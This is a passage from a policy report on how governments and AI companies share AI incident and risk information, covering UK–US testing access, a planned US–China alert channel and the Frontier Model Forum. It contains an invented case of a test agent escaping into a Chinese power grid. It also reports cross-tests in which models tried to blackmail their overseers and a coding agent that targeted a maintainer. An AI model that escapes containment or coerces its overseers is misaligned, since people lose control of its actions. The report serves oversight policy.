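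A calculation using the first section's game supports keeping the most sensitive material between two partners. Suppose each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, handling the report lowers the sender's payoff by 1, and a leak lowers it by 30. Sending the report to one partner then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6. Sending it to all nine other members raises the chance of at least one leak to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, and the expected loss to about 6. The sender might accept that if it received nine good reports in return, but most members have no frontier developer at home and little early access to models.

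Still, Thurnherr's top tier may be too broad for AI incidents. The paper focuses on reports that reveal a developer's weaknesses and so help someone steal its model. But a report that a company's agents broke into someone else's systems need not reveal how to break into the company itself. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed reports could go to the network, and Anthropic's log search after the Hugging Face breach suggests such reports would be useful.

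Many governments would have little to send now. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most. It also found marked gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. The assessment used only public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed any secret channels.

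### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides a legal basis for such exchanges. Article 78 sets confidentiality rules for the information authorities collect under the Act, including serious incident reports. Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

Its fifth paragraph, which Arnold and Llerena hoped the United States would use, allows but does not require exchanges with regulators outside the EU. Any exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and there must be a confidentiality arrangement with the other country.

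No arrangement of this kind for the AI Act appears to be public. If the Commission wanted one with Britain or the United States, it would have to decide which body to sign it with, because Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", and the British institute and CAISI are not regulators. They test models that companies offer them. The Commission belongs to the international network, but its promise to share "as appropriate" does not guarantee confidentiality. So when OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had no obvious way to pass confidential details to the British institute unless OpenAI agreed.

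A new arrangement could name the institutes as permitted recipients and specify whether they may show the material to their own regulators. Germany's experience with the NSA's search terms is a reason to settle that before an incident.

### The technology deal and the June export controls

A trade dispute was the first political threat to the British–American exchange. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI that covered joint research and common AI standards. American companies promised £31 billion of investment alongside it. In December Washington reportedly suspended the deal over disagreements about farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.

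Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks restarted in February 2026, but that the disputes over the tax and online safety were still stalled in late October. Kirkwood calls the revival partial and notes that companies have abandoned some of the promised investment.

The suspension does not seem to have stopped British testing. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic first left the British institute out of pre-release tests in September 2026, nine months after the suspension. British access depended on the companies, and a dispute about farm products and taxes gave them no reason to end it. The continued testing does not show how much CAISI and the institute told each other in those months.

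In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users until 1 July. The administration was responding to a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model on 26 June, and that OpenAI restricted a new model at the government's request.

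It is unclear whether the British institute lost access in those weeks. Bloomberg reported that the restriction applied to any foreign national, which would include British officials unless the US government exempted them. The institute may already have finished its pre-release tests, but losing access suddenly could still have interrupted follow-up work, such as checking whether a repaired safeguard worked. An agreement could prevent this by exempting named testers in allied governments from emergency restrictions, subject to strict security rules.

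### The hold on British testing in September 2026

Allied testers lost access in September. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month without giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

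On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

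The British institute could presumably still test models on general sale, but that is a poor substitute for early access. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the generally available Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Testers with only the public version would spend much of their time measuring the safeguards and could easily underestimate what the model can do without them.

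An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also cited the fact that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Securing its own systems first is reasonable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in government systems, and every extra tester increases the risk of a leak. But British hospitals and ministries also have weaknesses that Britain needs time to repair. The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to accept, because Britain had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. Perhaps Washington had always gone first but had previously finished in time for Britain to follow.

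The hold resembled the partial cut New Zealand experienced after 1985, because other cooperation continued. In the same week, the two governments announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Unlike New Zealand, Britain had apparently done nothing to provoke the hold.

Washington also vetoed sharing something that the companies, not the government, had produced. The White House only made a request, but Anthropic had lost two models to export controls three months earlier, so the companies had good reason to comply.

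A delay also makes the exchange less valuable to Washington. Suppose a British finding is worth 10 to the United States before a model's release, when the developer can still fix the problem, and 5 afterwards. If Washington loses 4 by sharing its own reports, as in the first section's game, the weight it must give the next round for sharing to remain worthwhile rises from 0.4 to 0.8. An American review that uses up the time before release could therefore weaken Washington's own reason to keep sharing.

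The White House reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change. Britain had no clause to invoke, so it relied on persuasion. A better agreement might let Washington review American models first, but limit that review to a fixed number of days and guarantee allied testers time with the models before release.

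### Offers to widen the circle

Two days after news of the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership between institutes. They plan regular exchanges on AI capabilities and risks, and will explore exchanging staff and coordinating tests. They will also use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This is closer to intelligence sharing than anything in the published summary of the 2024 memorandum, because some AI information would go through channels built for secrets. The announcement does not say which reports would qualify, and those channels would not help governments outside the Five Eyes.

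On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more open arrangement, a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders. His office published the remarks, and EconoTimes reported them in *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one. They would then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to expand it. Wong compared this to aviation, where reviewing near misses has helped improve safety standards.

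The reports would come from governments, businesses and other users of AI, whereas most current information comes from developers. A hospital that reports a failure in a product it bought has less to hide than the company that made it, though it may still fear embarrassment or lawsuits. But users often cannot see the cause of a failure, as Hugging Face found in July. The pilot would therefore work better if participants could question the developer and add its answers to the report.

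Wong made the proposal at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. The hosts said experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety, but they set no timetable and did not say anyone had accepted the pilot.

Britain's proposal is broader and less specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the technology should serve the public good. The British institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

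The second aim concerns what developers tell governments and the public. The announcement does not cover what governments would tell one another. That is harder to settle in the G20 than among allies, because the G20 includes China and Russia. A compact could still set common definitions and reporting deadlines for all members and leave the exchange of sensitive details to smaller groups. The Trump administration may resist even that, since it prefers to let developers largely police themselves.

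Burnham also offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. The offer is valuable because many of them could not build a comparable testing body. But if Washington or the companies withheld an unreleased American model from Britain, countries that rely on British tests would also go without the test results.

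## The United States and China: the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened. The United States and China have no experience of joint testing to build on, unlike the British and American institutes, which tested unreleased models together before the US government put British access on hold.

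### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

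Bessent had expected discussions within four to eight weeks, but they came after about four months. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Their talks included a proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Trump and Xi adopted the idea that week. On 25 September the White House announced both a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing does not seem to have adopted the term. *Urgent* (2026), a 26 September report by the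 Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on AI and a channel for "AI-related incidents". Xinhua's November article *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) uses "artificial intelligence" even when reporting an American speech about superintelligence.

This is probably only a difference in labels, since Trump wants American documents to use the new term for AI in general. But if an agent built on a mediocre model shut down a port, an official who wanted to avoid reporting the incident could argue that the agent wasn't super-intelligent. An agreed definition would remove that excuse.

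Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected a direct channel for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary had not listed testing or human control as subjects for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under Bessent's description, each government would report failures of its own country's AI. That is harder than sending terrorism warnings like those Washington gave Moscow and Tehran, which concerned other people's plots.

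Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the interview, does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but "minimum guardrails" may refer to the same promise about military decisions. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

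The two governments have thus agreed that a channel should exist. They have published very little about how it would work.

| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has the channel opened? | No announcement that it has |
| Who staffs it? | Neither government has named an office |
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, according to Bessent; the proposal discussed on 20 September was about threats to national security |
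| What does an alert contain? | No published list |
| What must the recipient do? | No published duty to acknowledge an alert, answer questions or help |
| May the recipient publish an alert or pass it on? | No published rule |
| May either side suspend the channel? | No published rule |

Some of these rules may exist in private, but if they don't, the first alert could make matters worse. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents to report or how to react to a report, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of the article, LaRoche also pointed to crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example to learn from.

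### How earlier notification agreements performed

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. Each agreed to announce in advance any launch that would send a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Either side could ask the other for information about an unclear event.

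Two parts of this text would suit AI incidents. The duty to notify covers *unexplained* incidents, so a government can't wait until it has found the cause. The duty also depends on how dangerous the event could become, so nobody has to prove damage first.

It is hard to say how well the main promise worked, because neither country ever had to report an accidental detonation that might have started a war. One discouraging episode came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Moscow did not tell Washington, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Soviet lawyers could have argued that the agreement did not cover false readings, but notifying Washington would also have revealed to an enemy that the warning system was unreliable. An AI developer's government would face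 the same temptation to keep quiet about a failed safeguard.

A channel for routine notices worked better. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which exchanged notices of missile launches and other arms control information. The staff used the link constantly, so they would have noticed a fault long before an emergency.

The United States and China made a looser arrangement in January 1998. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provides for regular meetings between officers on safety at sea and in the air, but does not oblige either side to report an incident within hours. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, reports that calls on the hotline between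 the two capitals went unanswered, as they had after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting under the maritime agreement, but not until that September.

China has also cancelled military talks to show displeasure. It called off the maritime meetings and other military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024. China never formally suspended a separate defence telephone link, which requires 48 hours' notice for a call. But Elmgren and Koh write that the cancellations made the link effectively unusable, and it went unused again in 2023 when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

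### The proposal modelled on the maritime agreement

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, nevertheless recommends the maritime agreement as a model. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. In the dialogue they propose, the two countries would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information about them and about each country's rules, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards.

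Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups would bring together technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as autonomous ships. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases.

The subgroups could prevent another mismatch like the one in Geneva. The design also provides for agreeing on definitions, which a telephone line alone would not do. But the maritime agreement's record suggests that Beijing would cancel the meetings during a quarrel over Taiwan, when an unexplained AI incident would be most dangerous. The alert line should therefore be separate from the dialogue and have its own staff, and both governments should promise to keep answering it even when they call off everything else.

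Elmgren and Koh, in an earlier preview of the institute's research, preferred that civilian agencies answer the channel because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political shocks. On the American side they suggested the State Department, supported by CAISI, because the department runs the American end of the nuclear centres. The Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Neither side would then have to go through its political leaders first to reach people who understand a technical message.

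They also wanted the channel to be voluntary and limited to technical facts, with regular non-emergency messages to keep it working. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but it leaves each government free to stay silent, as Moscow did in 1983.

### How serious an incident must be

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would keep out trivial reports, but it would probably also exclude the Hugging Face breach, even though a similar breach of a Chinese company by American agents might have greatly alarmed Beijing.

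Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out which criteria would catch the incidents that matter. They built a flowchart with eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
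4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country with effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems might share?

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The researchers then worked through ten incidents, varying the details to see when the result would change.

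| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users made sexualised deepfakes, about 6,700 images an hour at the peak | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
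| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | No severe harm, but a sign of wider risk |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to identify military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
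| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders and irreversible harm |
| Russian-linked websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Same |

The test supports a list of events that each country must always report, whether or not harm has followed. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, which a developer may be unable to do. For example, a company can discover that someone has stolen its model's weights without ever learning what the thief did with them.

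Their other recommendations fit a crisis line less well. Psychological harm to chatbot users has no clear beginning or end, so they propose monitoring its rate and escalating when it changes abnormally. American and Chinese officials could compare such figures at a regular meeting, since the figures do not need immediate attention.

The military exclusion would also be a poor fit. Each government has most reason to fear an attack when a military system is involved, so a channel that left out those incidents would miss some of the most dangerous misunderstandings. The two militaries may cover this gap themselves. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

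The ten cases are a small test, and the people who designed the flowchart also judged the results. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The deepfake and psychological harm cases, for example, did not reach the severe level in any single category, so escalating them required a judgement about their total harm.

The espionage case raises the harder question of when officials using this channel should consider intent. The flowchart ignores intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. Elmgren and Koh want to keep clearly adversarial attacks by states out of the channel because it is not meant for accusations. Both positions are reasonable, but only if officials judge intent after the first alert. A government that had to rule out a deliberate attack before sending an alert would be silent when the other side most needed to hear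 from it.

How sure should a government be that an incident is serious before it sends an alert? For terrorism warnings, the test was whether the value of prevention, *a*, exceeded the cost of the warning, *c*. If the incident has only a probability *p* of being serious, and each false alarm costs *k* in lost credibility and attention, the condition becomes

*pa* ≥ *c* + (1 − *p*)*k*, or *p* ≥ (*c* + *k*)/(*a* + *k*).

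With *a* = 100, *c* = 2 and *k* = 8, the government should send an alert once it thinks there is a 9% chance that the incident is serious. If false alarms did no harm (*k* = 0), the threshold would be 2%. So two grades of message make sense. An urgent alert has a high *k* because it wakes people, while a routine notice that someone reads the next morning can have a much lower threshold.

### An invented case: a blackout in Guangdong

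An American company is testing an agent on software that controls electricity networks. The agent escapes the test environment and enters the systems of a power company in Guangdong. Part of a city loses power for two hours. That night the American company's engineers find its connections to Chinese addresses, shut the agent down and call the US government. The engineers don't yet know whether the agent caused the blackout, how it escaped, or whether an outsider had taken control of it.

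Washington knows this much only because the company chose to call; no federal law clearly required it to. China had a reporting mandate by 2025, so Beijing might learn of its own companies' incidents more reliably, though it could still decide not to pass them on. Gomez and colleagues note that developers in general see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them.

The official on duty could wait for the engineers to find the cause. By then the Chinese company may have traced the connections to California, and Beijing would be considering how to respond to what looks like an American attack on its power supply. The official could also call the incident an accident at once, without knowing whether that is true. If investigators later find that a hacker or an employee directed the agent, Beijing will doubt the next message too.

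An incomplete alert that makes no claim about the cause avoids both problems. The official can add details as the engineers confirm them.

| When | What the alert should contain | What the sender can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour of the company's call | Addresses the agent used; times of the connections; systems it entered; whether it has stopped; a named contact; a statement that the cause is unknown | The company's name; the model; how the agent escaped |
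| Within a day | Commands the agent ran on the Chinese systems; passwords it obtained; corrections to the first alert | Details of the model and its training |
| Within weeks | The cause, as far as investigators know it; what the company has changed | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet |

The Guangdong company can block the addresses and search its logs at once, even if it distrusts American motives. It may also find that the agent entered the network an hour after the blackout began, which would suggest that something else caused it. Establishing that requires both sides' records, so the alert should include a request for Chinese logs as well as an offer of American ones.

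The duty official should not vouch for the rest of the American government either. An intelligence agency might have been running a secret operation in the same network, and a civilian office would probably not know. The official should therefore say "We have not established the cause", which would still be true in that case, rather than "no American agency was involved".

The same rules have to be acceptable to both governments when a Chinese AI agent causes a blackout in Texas. China would hesitate to send an alert that might be quoted in a sanctions announcement or used in an American court. The governments could agree not to publish each other's alerts without consent and not to use them as evidence. The government receiving an alert would still know what it said, but would have to prove its case from its own logs.

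### Capability, deception and cover for an attack

An alert may reveal to a rival how capable a country's models are. If an agent breaks into a power network without being told to, it shows an ability its developer might have preferred to hide. In the Guangdong case, however, the victim's logs already contain much of that evidence, so the alert reveals little more. The risk is much greater for a near miss inside an American laboratory, which Beijing would otherwise never hear about. The two governments would therefore do better to start with incidents that have already reached the other country's systems. They could add near misses later, in sanitised reports.

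Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed something similar at an event there in October. He called it "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, including ones already public, without first negotiating exactly what each had to disclose.

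The next objection is that a government could attack deliberately and then report an accident. In the Guangdong case, suppose Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Suppose they also think Washington would report 90% of real accidents in time, and would send the same message as cover after 20% of deliberate attacks. An alert would then lower their estimate to about 9%. If they thought Washington was as likely to send the alert after an attack as after an accident, their estimate would stay at 30%.

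The channel also creates a less obvious risk, because the absence of an alert becomes evidence too. On the same figures, the officials' estimate of the probability of a deliberate attack rises from 30% to 77% if no alert arrives. That would be a bad mistake if the American developer had simply not noticed its agent's escape. If the officials know that Washington learns of only 40% of accidents in time, however, silence raises their estimate to just 36%. Each government should therefore tell the other how much its own reporting system is likely to miss, even if that is embarrassing.

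An alert might also persuade the victim to lower its defences while an attack continues. A text hosted by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns of the opposite error, that officials could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Including details that the recipient can check helps with both problems. A deliberate attacker that reveals the addresses and stolen passwords it is using will lose the use of them, because the victim will block them. The attacker could still give up one agent to hide another, so the recipient should act on the details without treating the alert as an all-clear. The agreement could state that no alert obliges the recipient to stop defending itself.

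### What each government wants

Bessent has presented the dialogue as a way to manage shared risks while the United States stays ahead. In Beijing he said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and suggested that this lead was why China wanted to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators gave nearly the opposite explanation before the September summit, saying that Washington had called for the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each explanation favors the side that gave it, but the difference does not prevent an agreement.

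Xi has asked for more cooperation than Trump seems to want. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel is acceptable to both partly because it doesn't restrain either country's developers.

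Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to fear roughly the same dangers, and they see signs that they do. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They write that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have changed the US administration's approach to the risks.

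Shared fear may not be enough when the two countries quarrel about something else. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could test the détente. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that the September agreements' emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

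The American experts at Brookings had modest hopes. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control does not suit AI because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges, for example on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, could improve safety without binding limits. That subject could give the channel's staff routine work between emergencies.

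They could also practise on an incident that is already public, such as the Hugging Face breach. Both sides could compare the alert they would have sent with what happened, and neither would have to reveal a secret. If the American and Chinese teams disagreed about whether the breach deserved an alert, they would learn that their definitions differed before a real emergency.

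## Rival AI companies: the Frontier Model Forum and direct exchanges

The United States and China have not yet announced that their channel is open, but six American AI companies have had one since March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of their most advanced models through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that four of them founded in 2023. These companies compete for the same customers, so they have commercial reasons for secrecy that mostly do not apply to allied intelligence services. They also have several reasons under American law to withhold information.

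### What the 2025 agreement covers

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); poisoned training data |
| Threats | Who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and by what route |
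| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; model autonomy |

According to the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the recipient may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety or security. These include detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning for incidents. A company that receives a new jailbreak may therefore block it or train its model to resist it, but may not use it in a sales pitch against the sender.

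The Forum has published less about how a report passes from one company to another. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies. Its legal and technical systems are meant to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a recipient may pass a report to a contractor or a government, whether the sender can demand its deletion, or what happens to a company that breaks the rules. Intelligence pacts are much more explicit about onward sharing and deletion.

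The agreement also has no category for incidents, but it would probably still cover an agent's escape from a test, because the escape reveals a weak safeguard or a capability of concern. However, in slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May, the Frontier Model Forum states that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The issue brief argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

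That concern is reasonable, but the events of summer 2026 do not support relying on voluntary sharing alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has mentioned any private warning given between the first irregular activity in May and the public news of the Hugging Face breach in July.

Competition makes sharing harder to sustain in the first section's game. Suppose that a report worth *b* to the receiver also costs the sender a fraction *z* of *b* in lost business, because the receiver's product improves. When both share, each ends the round with *b* − *c* − *zb*, and the condition for sharing becomes

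*w* ≥ *c*/*b* + *z*.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.4 when the companies do not compete. It rises to 0.7 if *z* is 0.3, and sharing becomes impossible once *z* reaches 0.6. These results support the agreement's narrow scope. A report about a jailbreak has a low *z* because few customers choose a model for its resistance to one prompt, and because a disaster at one company could bring regulation on all of them. A report about a dangerous capability has a higher *z* because competitors learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

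### Little public evidence of use

Read literally, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that all six members have shared information under the agreement. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but doesn't describe any of them.

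Neither document contains any statistics. The Forum has not published how many reports its members sent, how quickly they arrived, or whether all six companies contributed. Even South Korea's military has released counts of its exchanges with Japan, so publishing an annual total should not endanger any secrets. In May the Forum promised more updates over the following months, but its *Publications* page listed no newer report on sharing when it was archived in September.

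In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of distillation through the Forum, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in an online article, *Frontier Model Forum*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the three companies wanted to stop Chinese developers from copying their models this way. Walsh thought distrustful states could cooperate on narrow topics, and this case is similar because all three companies lose if outsiders copy their work.

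### The cross-tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic also dealt with each other directly. In June and July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

These models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product. Each gave the other access through its ordinary developer interface and relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Neither handed over model weights or training data.

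OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. All the models except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs. In artificial scenarios designed to tempt them, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the people in charge of them.

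Each company reported some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the findings more credible. The comparisons are still rough, because each company had built its tests mainly around its own models and knew less about how to get the best results from the other's. The exercise was also very different from a confidential exchange of incident reports, because both companies knew they would publish the results and any outsider could have tested the same models, though with more safeguards in place.

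The companies kept this cooperation separate from their commercial disputes. In early August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but told Wired that access for benchmarking and safety evaluations would continue. The cut was partial, like the one New Zealand experienced, except that Anthropic said publicly what access would remain.

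It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. A second round on unreleased models would be more useful but would also reveal more to a competitor. Developers can more easily give access to the government institutes that test such models, because the institutes don't sell competing products.

### Antitrust law and the lawsuit of September 2026

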